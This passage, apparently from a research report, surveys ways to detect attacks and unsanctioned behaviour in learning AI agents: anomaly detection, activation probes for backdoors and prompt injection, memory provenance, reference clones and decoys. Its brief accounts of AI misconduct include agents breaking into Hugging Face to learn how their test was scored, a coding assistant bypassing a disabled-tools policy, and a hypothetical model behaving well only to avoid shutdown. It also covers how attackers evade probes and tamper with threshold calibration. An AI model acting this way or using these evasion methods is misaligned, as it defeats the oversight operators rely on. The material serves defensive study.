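| Zavrak's random forest, all attacks in ATBench | 61% | 21% | 6% | 0.3% |

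Skynet's lead is based on only five false alarms, so its true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%, even before allowing for the mismatch between collections. AlignmentCheck's result depends heavily on the data. On AgentDrift, the same version flagged 31% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 5% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks.

The table also leaves out faults, which would take up much of the analysts' time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are attacks and 200 contain a mistake by the agent. If Skynet performed as it did on ATBench, it would flag about 7 of the attacks, 151 of the mistakes and 87 of the remaining sessions. Only 3% of its alarms would be attacks. The company may want to know about the mistakes too, but an analyst would have to sort them from the attacks by hand.

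A record of where each value came from would make that sorting faster. If the agent sent data to an address that appeared only in an outsider's message, and the user didn't ask for anything like that, an attack is much more likely than a mistake. The evidence is weaker if the user asked the agent to deal with whatever was in the inbox, because honest suppliers also send new addresses.

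## Can a model's internal activity show that it acted for an abnormal reason?

A language model converts its input text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in dozens of successive layers before producing each word. Unlike the model's parameters, which are the same for every request, activations depend on the text being processed. The cause of an action is often unclear from behaviour alone, so researchers hope that activations will differ when the same action has a different cause.

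Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is much easier to read, but it may become a less dependable source of explanation as models grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute examines how such advances could weaken oversight in general in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one thing, such as a harmful request. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. Researchers first used probes to study what information a model's layers contain, and have since turned them into safety monitors that need little computation, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Most probes must be trained on examples of what they should detect, and a security team may have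 none for a new kind of attack.

### What counts as the normal reason

In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a method that needs only examples of normal behaviour. His essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the usual explanation no longer applies.

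In mechanistic anomaly detection, the developer would collect trusted cases and explain, from the model's own calculations, why it produces its outputs on them. A detector would then check whether that explanation also covers each new case. In ARC's notation, f(x) is a number that summarises the model's output on an input x, and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the aim is to find how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons. Whether an input counts as an anomaly therefore depends on how the model handles it, not on how strange the input looks.

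Backdoors are a convenient test because researchers who plant one know which outputs it produced. ARC expects it to be far easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to find the backdoor before then. Even a detector that reliably recognises triggers could therefore leave a backdoor undiscovered until somebody used it.

When Christiano wrote the essay, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and he thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Experiments have mostly used a simpler substitute, measuring how far new activations are from those in trusted cases.

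Take a model that approves invoices, and imagine that only three of its activations matter. One is high when the invoice matches a purchase order, one when it contains a phrase that an attacker planted in training, and one when it matches a standing contract. The model approves the invoice if they add up to at least 1. In the trusted cases the first averages 1.2 and the others 0, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The distance from the trusted cases is

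D = √Σ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is each activation on the new invoice, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its trusted mean and standard deviation.

| Invoice | Order | Planted phrase | Contract | Total | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trusted case | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Attacker's invoice | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| First invoice under a new contract | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 15.6 |

The model approves all three invoices with the same total, so its output doesn't distinguish them. The distance is large enough to flag the attacker's invoice, but it is exactly as large for the legitimate one. Activations in a real model don't come with labels such as "planted phrase", so an analyst would have to work out what the unusual ones meant.

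### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), of the research group EleutherAI, tested the idea on "quirky" language models, which they fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. EleutherAI's *mad research update* explains that the model answered as accurately as it could when the prompt named Alice, and used one consistent but unreliable method for Bob. Because that method was sometimes right, the model could reach the same answer in two ways. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

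Some of that success may have come from the names, because a detector trained only on Alice's prompts can do well by flagging any prompt without her name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names of each kind. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with names not used in training. In a comparison on one model, this made detection worse, or no better, for every kind of question but one.

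Their results depended heavily on the type of question. These are the average and best AUROCs across the detectors they tried, for four of the ten types:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
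| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors also scored near chance on three other types with Llama, but it had never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on those, so there was little to detect. Llama had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, so the detectors really did fail on those two. The population questions also contained an unintended shift, because "true" was the right answer to all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. That harmless change may have hidden the signal in Llama, although the detectors on Mistral worked despite it.

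The most encouraging result came from questions on which Alice and Bob agreed, where a distance-based detector scored 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama, slightly better than on questions where they disagreed. The answers couldn't have helped the detector, since they were the same for both. But it may only have detected a Bob-like name in the prompt, rather than a different way of working out the answer. Detecting such a cue would be enough to catch a backdoor, but it would be much less useful when the model changes its method without any cue.

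Trying more kinds of detector didn't help much. Johnston and colleagues found that most activation-based methods succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 or more between some of them. Running several together would therefore mostly repeat the same test.

### Comparing a new output with trusted examples

Keenan and two colleagues at the University of Melbourne returned to Christiano's idea of explanation in 2026 and avoided measuring activations altogether. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* has these steps:

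1. Collect a small set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its parameters a little.
3. For each copy, measure how badly it predicts the trusted answers, and how badly it predicts the original model's output on the new input.
4. Calculate how closely the two errors rise and fall together across the copies.
5. Flag the new output if the average correlation is low.

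If the changes that spoil the trusted answers also spoil the new one, both probably depend on the same calculations. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it tends to rely on parameters that the trusted answers barely use.

On several types of backdoor in language models, the method's AUROC was consistently above 0.98. It also worked on models altered to hide a backdoor from detectors that read activations. These results are much stronger than the Alice and Bob results, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. An attacker who trained a model to fool the new method might also have more success. Checking an output requires running it through many copies of the model, so the method seems more practical for investigating a suspicious payment than for screening every message.

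### Catching a change of task

For prompt injection, a monitor can compare the model with itself, just before and just after it reads outside text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, called a deviation from the user's instructions "task drift" and built a detector named TaskTracker. It records the activations at the last word, or part of a word, of the user's request. It records them again once the model has also read the document, and subtracts:

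d = h(request + document) − h(request).

A linear probe then classifies d as clean or poisoned.

The team trained the probe on encyclopedia paragraphs with ordinary instructions planted in them, such as trivia questions. The test documents contained malicious requests, coding tasks and attempts to override a model's safety training, none of which appeared in the training data. The best probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models. On a harder private set that included long documents, code and emails, the score was 0.934 without further training and 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

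TaskTracker detects instructions in the wrong place, regardless of who wrote them or why. A second version of the detector measured the distance between the two sets of activations. On one model, clean paragraphs averaged 0.55 and attacks averaged 1.57. Ordinary chatbot conversations that the model had to summarise averaged 1.15, because they are full of instructions. That average dropped to 0.54 when the prompt strongly warned the model to ignore those instructions.

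The distance was also about the same whether or not the model went on to obey the planted instruction. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two linear probes, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether the model would follow it. Both use attention, a measure of how much each part of the model draws on each earlier word, to compare reliance on the developer's instructions with reliance on the document. If one part gives 30% of its attention to the instructions and 20% to the document, its ratio is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The system refuses a request only if both probes flag it. On six downloadable models, its detection of injections stayed near-perfect, and it refused far fewer requests that the model would have handled safely.

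The distinction also helps investigators. An injection that the model ignored is still evidence that somebody may have tried to attack it, but the company has less to clean up.

### Attackers who know about the probe

In the 2024 tests, the only attacks designed to beat TaskTracker were two simple attempts by its own developers, which failed. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers told participants how the defences worked and gave feedback on each attempt.

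When the organisers replayed about 25,000 working attacks from the first phase, the original TaskTracker caught 76%. Versions that read the activations of two newer models caught 95% and 88%. On 3,688 attacks from the second phase, the three versions caught between 90% and 99.8%. None flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails.

Those percentages overstate how well the detector works, since many of the attacks were aimed at other defences. In a scenario where attackers had to make GPT-4o-mini send out a profit forecast from another email, 44% of the teams that attacked TaskTracker eventually beat it. The figure was 60% for a commercial text classifier and 32% for a language model asked to judge each email. Only 17% got past all the defences combined. Across the first phase, teams that beat TaskTracker had failed 159 times on average before their first success. A company that blocked a sender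 after a few failures would stop many such attackers, unless they could practise on a copy of the detector first.

Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, tested a more capable attacker who could optimise the planted text against several probes at once. They found that detectors based on changes in activations were not robust to this attack. An alarm from a probe is still useful, but the absence of one is weak evidence that no attack took place, especially if the attacker can obtain a similar model and probe.

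### What happens when the model is updated

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. Compressing the parameters to save memory lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Performance fell most for probes for private information and least for probes related to refusals.

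New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present in a different form. A developer can often avoid full retraining by running the same unlabelled text through both versions and learning to convert the new activations into the old form. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests, but the standard was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70.

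A probe can also become unusable while keeping its AUROC. AUROC measures only how reliably attacks score higher than harmless requests, but the probe raises an alarm whenever a score passes a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying models with other public versions. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC in the main tests moved by more than 0.0058. At 10,000 harmless prompts a day, that means about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. If the harmless scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause this increase.

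The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main tests and fell by at least half in one. A fall is easier to overlook because teams have little reason to complain about fewer alarms.

As a simple repair, the developer can keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the new model and move the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. This worked in all nine tests from the first phase of the study, but an attacker can undermine it by tampering with the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold let through at least 98% of harmful prompts. An attacker who controlled the update itself had less success, but could sometimes reduce detection of one category of harm without triggering either of two routine checks. A further check with labelled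 examples from that category caught the change.

### New skills and familiar motives

A well-maintained detector may still flag a legitimate new skill as abnormal, as it did the first invoice under the new contract. Keenan and colleagues found that their method flags backdoored images and also images unlike the trusted ones. In one image classifier, the two kinds formed separate clusters, so an analyst might be able to sort anomalies into types after the alarm. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Clusters group outputs by how the model produced them, so somebody still has to find out who caused the change.

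Adding approved examples of the new skill to the trusted set should reduce these alarms, provided that the examples are clean.

Unsanctioned behaviour creates the opposite problem, because the reason for it may be familiar. Christiano hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would catch a model that behaved well in training only to avoid being shut down, and later acted against its operators. He hoped that its good and bad behaviour would come from different mechanisms, even though both served the same goal. According to the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how their test was scored. Trying to do well in the test probably explains much of their permitted work too. If "the normal reason" covers anything done to get a good score, the break-in counts as normal. A narrower definition would flag it, but would also flag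 many harmless new ways of solving a problem.

### Who can see the activations

Developers can monitor activations in models they run themselves. Shire and Kim note that Google's research on activation probes informed the ones it deployed to detect misuse of Gemini. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has the same access. Most customers use a hosted model and receive only its output, so they cannot use Qin and colleagues' method, for example, which needs attention scores from inside the model.

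These customers can run a second, downloadable model on the same documents and probe that one instead. The email contest did this, using probes on Microsoft's Phi models to protect GPT-4o-mini, whose activations OpenAI doesn't publish. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already suggested using a stable second model to avoid refitting the probe whenever the main model changes. A probe on the second model can flag a document that contains instructions, but it can't show whether the hosted model followed them or why it made a particular payment.

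## Can records of authorised change separate learning from tampering?

Security teams can use baselines, sequence monitors and probes to check whether a learning system is working in its usual way, but legitimate learning can change how it works as easily as an attack can. They can instead check whether each change came from a source that was allowed to make it. This requires provenance, a verifiable record of where a model, a memory or a change came from and who approved it.

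Suppose the invoice agent pays a regular supplier the usual amount, but into a new bank account. The agent used the same tools in the same order as last month, and suppliers do change banks. A provenance record could show that the account number reached the agent's memory in an email on 3 March and that nobody at the company confirmed it. That gives the team something specific to check, no matter how much the agent's habits have changed since March, though it doesn't prove fraud.

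### Signatures, change logs and identities

To sign a model file, the developer's software calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The developer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. The check fails if an attacker swaps or edits the file afterwards, even if the altered model passes every test.

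A signature can't expose anything that happened before the signing. A developer that unknowingly trained a model on the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would sign the backdoored model in good faith. An attacker who steals the key can also sign anything. The Nx attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions under the package's real name.

An agent can change while its model file stays the same, so a company can also log every edit to the prompt and the list of tools, with its author, time and approver. It can then regularly compare the versions in use with the last approved ones. This would probably have caught the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, because the edit had bypassed xAI's review, and nobody would have had to judge whether Grok's answers were normal.

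The comparison misses harmful edits that somebody approved. It also misses prompt injection, because an instruction inside a document isn't an edit to the prompt. And it can miss changes in an approved tool that another company runs, because the text the tool returns can change while its name and version number stay the same.

Agents often work under a person's account, which is why Huntress had to match timestamps with chat logs to separate Codex's commands from an intruder's. If the agent has its own account and key, an intruder who has only the developer's password can't pass as the agent. A separate identity also lets defenders block individual agents. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a small laboratory exercise in which every agent had a signed identity, and the software guarding the target cut off three of five attacking agents while the others kept their access.

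An identity shows which agent acted, but not who was directing it. The AI tools that the Nx malware started would have had genuine identities, and so would an invoice agent that followed a hidden instruction.

### Source labels on memories

People can approve changes to a prompt, but nobody has time to approve every note that an agent writes to its memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes how text from an untrusted web page or document can enter memory, stay there unnoticed and influence what the agent does later. Software can at least label each note with its source.

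In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such labels. Six language models each ran a simulated office assistant through five runs of 60 sessions. The assistant kept details of 20 invented companies, such as where to send payments. The user stated some details directly, while others appeared only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email.

Over the five runs, each model also met 150 planted items. Some gave a false value, and others were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Up to 40 sessions later, the user made a request that depended on the same topic. Motwani compared three arrangements:

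- **No defence.** Memories carried no labels.
- **Labels shown.** The model could see whether a memory came from the user or from outside, but nothing stopped it from using either kind.
- **Labels enforced.** An outside memory couldn't start an action. If an action needed an outside value, the software showed the user where the value came from and asked for confirmation. The simulated user wrongly approved one planted value in ten.

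| Model | Planted items saved to memory | Attacks that worked, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without labels, the models differed mostly in what they saved. A keyword filter on new memories made no difference for any of them.

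When the models could see the labels and had both a value from the user and one from outside, they used the user's value in all 990 cases where they used either. When they had only an outside value, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases. A company that only displays labels is therefore relying on the model not to act on outside values, and the next update could change that behaviour.

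Enforcement stopped every attack on five of the models. The few attacks that succeeded on Llama all had the user's approval, and the success rate rose to 15% when the user approved half of the planted values. The software then stored each approved value as the user's own statement, so one careless click could cause a thief's account number to be treated as coming from an approved source.

The defence also reduced performance when nobody was attacking. With enforcement, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100% with no defence. Displaying labels without enforcing them caused a larger drop for some models, and Gemini fell from 100% to 70%. Without enforcement, the software could merge the user's statement with an outside one and label the result untrusted. The agent then asked for something the user had already told it.

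The labels didn't separate attacks from legitimate change. A real supplier's new account number and a thief's both came from outside, so the user had to tell them apart. Motwani's simulated user always approved the correct values, while a real accountant might have to telephone the supplier to be sure. The attacks were also simple texts that didn't adapt to the defence, which Baek and colleagues describe as a common limitation in research on agent security.

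#### False statements from outside

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted ordinary false statements in an agent's memory, for example that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections blocked none of the 360 false memories. A better filter would probably have failed too, because an instruction to copy files to a strange address at least looks odd, while nothing in a sentence about playlists shows that the number is wrong.

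Karunanidhi's system also ranked memories by source. Each memory's score combined its similarity to the question with a penalty if it came from outside. An outside memory therefore ranked above a trusted one if

w × (its lead in similarity) > penalty,

where w is the weight given to similarity. At the default setting, a lead of 0.175 was enough. The false memories had gained 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the ranking made no measurable difference.

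Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245, with similarity contributing at most 0.45. An outside memory now needed a similarity lead of about 0.54 (0.245/0.45), which in practice excluded most outside material. In a test where most outside material was harmless, this raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers had come from outside, the system retrieved none of the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi, who was testing their own product, found no setting that resisted the attack without excluding useful outside material.

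Other designs run into the same difficulty:

- *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that an attacker can earn a high trust score by sounding confident if the score depends on a memory's content. It recommends capping the score at the trust placed in the source, so that trust = min(source, content).
- *SMSR* (2026) tested signatures on individual memories. They cut the success rate of unsigned attacks from between 93% and 100% to zero. Attacks that came in through a channel that signs its entries passed the signature check, and a second defence still let about 38% of them succeed in one test.
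- A stricter filter in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) rejected all 23 memories that the agent tried to save. The memory stayed clean because it stayed empty.

### Undoing a change

A team that discovers a poisoned memory can restore the agent's memory from before the attack. If the forged email arrived on 3 March and the team discovers it on 3 June, restoring the earlier memory also deletes three months of legitimate learning. A selective rollback removes only what came from the email, including any conclusions the agent drew from it.

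Selective rollback depends on good records. Motwani found that it worked only if the source label survived when the agent rewrote the information in its own notes. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes signing each memory and linking it to the user's request, the planning step and the tool call that produced it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent wrote each memory and who later changed it, so a team can isolate everything a compromised agent wrote, though that may include many legitimate memories. Motwani also cites a benchmark in which repairs often removed harmless memories along with the malicious one.

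Restoring an older model has its own limits. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a rollback of an AI component used in cyber defence. It also warns that earlier models may have the same flaw as the current one. For example, a backdoor from the original training data would probably be in every saved version. Restoring a model or a memory also doesn't bring back money the agent has already paid out.

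### Comparing the live system with a reference copy

*Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) proposes that providers of AI systems that defend computer networks keep a clone of the system running under controlled conditions. The provider would regularly subject the clone to simulated attacks to establish how it behaves, and would continuously compare the live system with it. A larger divergence would raise a more serious alarm.

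A clone can expose a change made only to the live system, such as a poisoned memory, but not a backdoor that was already there when the provider made the copy. The researchers also accepted that the clone and their other safeguards might cost too much for ordinary commercial systems.

They warned that raising an alarm at every divergence (a threshold of 0%) could make monitoring unfeasible, but thought it might be practical for systems built in-house and trained against simulated attacks. It wouldn't be practical for most of today's agents, because two identical copies often give different results by chance. If the copies differed on 5% of tasks, a company with 10,000 tasks a day would get 500 false alarms a day.

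Legitimate learning widens the gap between the clone and the live system. Suppose that after a year the live system correctly handles 12% of its 10,000 daily tasks in a new way, while an attacker alters 10 of them a day. Even ignoring chance variation, the attacker causes fewer than 1% of the differences. The clone has missed a year of new suppliers, tools and corrections, so it no longer shows how the live system should behave. Making a new clone from the live system would copy any tampering too.

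The company could use its records to apply each approved change, and nothing else, to the clone. If the live system still differed from the clone by more than chance would explain, that would suggest something had reached the live system without approval. This should work fairly well for prompts, tools and stored memories. It is less exact for retraining, because two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Poisoned data from an approved source would still go unnoticed, since both versions would learn from it.

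#### Repeated test questions

A customer who rents a model can't clone it or check its file, but can keep asking it the same questions. A change in the answers could reveal that the provider has substituted a cheaper model, or that an attacker is redirecting requests to a different one.

Asking 50 short questions a day can be enough to detect a completely different model. Suppose the customer finds 50 that the approved model answers in the same way 98% of the time, so that it gives one unexpected answer a day on average. If five or more unexpected answers in a day trigger an alarm, and the answers are independent, an unchanged model will cause a false alarm about once every ten months. A substitute that gives the expected answer only 85% of the time will trigger the alarm on 89% of days.

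Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A backdoored model will give the expected answers unless a question contains the trigger. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, on average only 0.4 of the 50 daily questions would have gone to the wrong servers, and many of those answers might have been normal. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send them to the original model, so the questions should resemble the customer's ordinary requests.

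A legitimate update can change a model's answers as much as a secret substitution can. To interpret an alarm about changed answers, the customer needs the provider's record of when it updated the model and what it changed.

### Decoys

A decoy is a false asset that no legitimate task needs, such as a password that opens nothing. Using it is suspicious no matter how the agent normally behaves, so a decoy can remain useful as the agent learns. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance encouraging critical infrastructure operators and smaller security teams to use decoys (Zorz, 2026).

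Ghifiardi tested decoys against small language models that tried to steal records from a mock database. At first, a debugging page leaked the real access key, and the decoys were elsewhere on the site. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, read the real key and took the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a false one. In 20 new sessions with a different model, the agent used the false key 19 times and lost its access each time. It never obtained the records, but it also failed in all 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had closed the leak without adding a false key. Closing the leak was therefore enough to stop the theft, though the false key helped to detect the attacker.

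#### Agents that take the bait without an attacker

Legitimate agents can touch decoys too. In one of Ghifiardi's later exercises, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the false key it found there and lost its access. In two other exercises, one legitimate agent saw the false key but did not use it, and another ran out of time. Three agents are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

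The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often legitimate agents touch the decoy. If 10 of 10,000 daily sessions are attacks and the decoy catches 95% of them, about half the alarms will be real when agents also touch it in one legitimate session in 1,000. That is much better than the sequence monitors managed at the same attack rate. If agents touch it in one legitimate session in 100, only about 9% of the alarms will be real.

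Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduces a decoy meant to catch any "overly-curious agent". The decoy is an entry for a false tool server in the settings file where coding agents look for such servers. A company using the decoy can set an alarm to go off when an agent connects to the false server, or only when the agent tries to use one of the server's tools, which appear to supply passwords. Thinkst recommends the second option for companies that already use tool servers.

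In Thinkst's demonstration, an organisation's policy had disabled tool servers, but a coding assistant read the file anyway and wrote its own commands to contact the decoy. Thinkst presents this as an advantage because it shows a company when an agent bypasses its restrictions. But no attacker was involved, so an alarm from this decoy may well indicate unsanctioned behaviour rather than an attack.

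Better placement of false credentials can reduce accidental alarms. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials, and the model sees only false ones. The agent can do its work without repeating any credential, so a false one in its output is a strong sign of a leak. The design doesn't cover credentials that the agent passes to a tool, which would be an obvious way to send them out.

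Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with an easily reversed step, such as suspending the agent for 15 minutes. The team could use that time to check what the agent had read before using the decoy. A hidden instruction to look for passwords would point to an attack.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's draft profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Megas and colleagues published it on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. On its website, NIST now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence") and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". It held three more working sessions in April and May 2026, and had said it would release the next draft, the initial public draft, during 2026.

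The December draft's tables on detection include two recommendations that bear directly on learning systems. The first is to track, log and monitor AI traffic separately from other network traffic, so that a company can easily see whether a person or an AI system caused an event. The second, which has a higher priority, is to monitor what AI systems do. This may include checking their inputs for attacks and their behaviour for anomalies. For AI used in cyber defence, the anomalies listed include unexpected file writes and calls to other software.

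Separate traffic records can't distinguish a hijacked agent from one that is working normally. The tables also leave each company to decide what counts as anomalous in a system that is supposed to change. The section on responding to incidents is more helpful for finding the cause. It recommends tracking dataset versions and training settings, and examining model logs and provenance data.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed.

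The distinction between unsanctioned behaviour and an attack is useful, but a team may not be able to apply it until late in an investigation. Alibaba's ROME incident, for example, would count as unsanctioned behaviour only if no outsider had planted an instruction to mine cryptocurrency, and Alibaba's team didn't report checking for one.

#### Changes fixed in advance

A learning system would be of little use if every update needed a new official approval. Article 43 of the EU AI Act therefore exempts certain changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change doesn't require a new official assessment if the provider specified it in the technical documentation for the first one.

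Under the Act as passed in 2024, its duties would start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan, and finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, explains how it will carry out and test them, and assesses their risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

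Regulators designed both arrangements mainly to keep products safe, but a security team could also use such a plan as a written rule for how a system may learn. Suppose a tumour-detection device may retrain every three months on scans from five named hospitals, provided it still finds 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. A monitor could flag an update in the wrong month, or one that used scans from a sixth hospital, without any data on the device's normal behaviour. It could miss an attacker who poisoned the scans at one of the approved hospitals, if those scans taught the device to overlook a type of tumour too rare to affect the test score.
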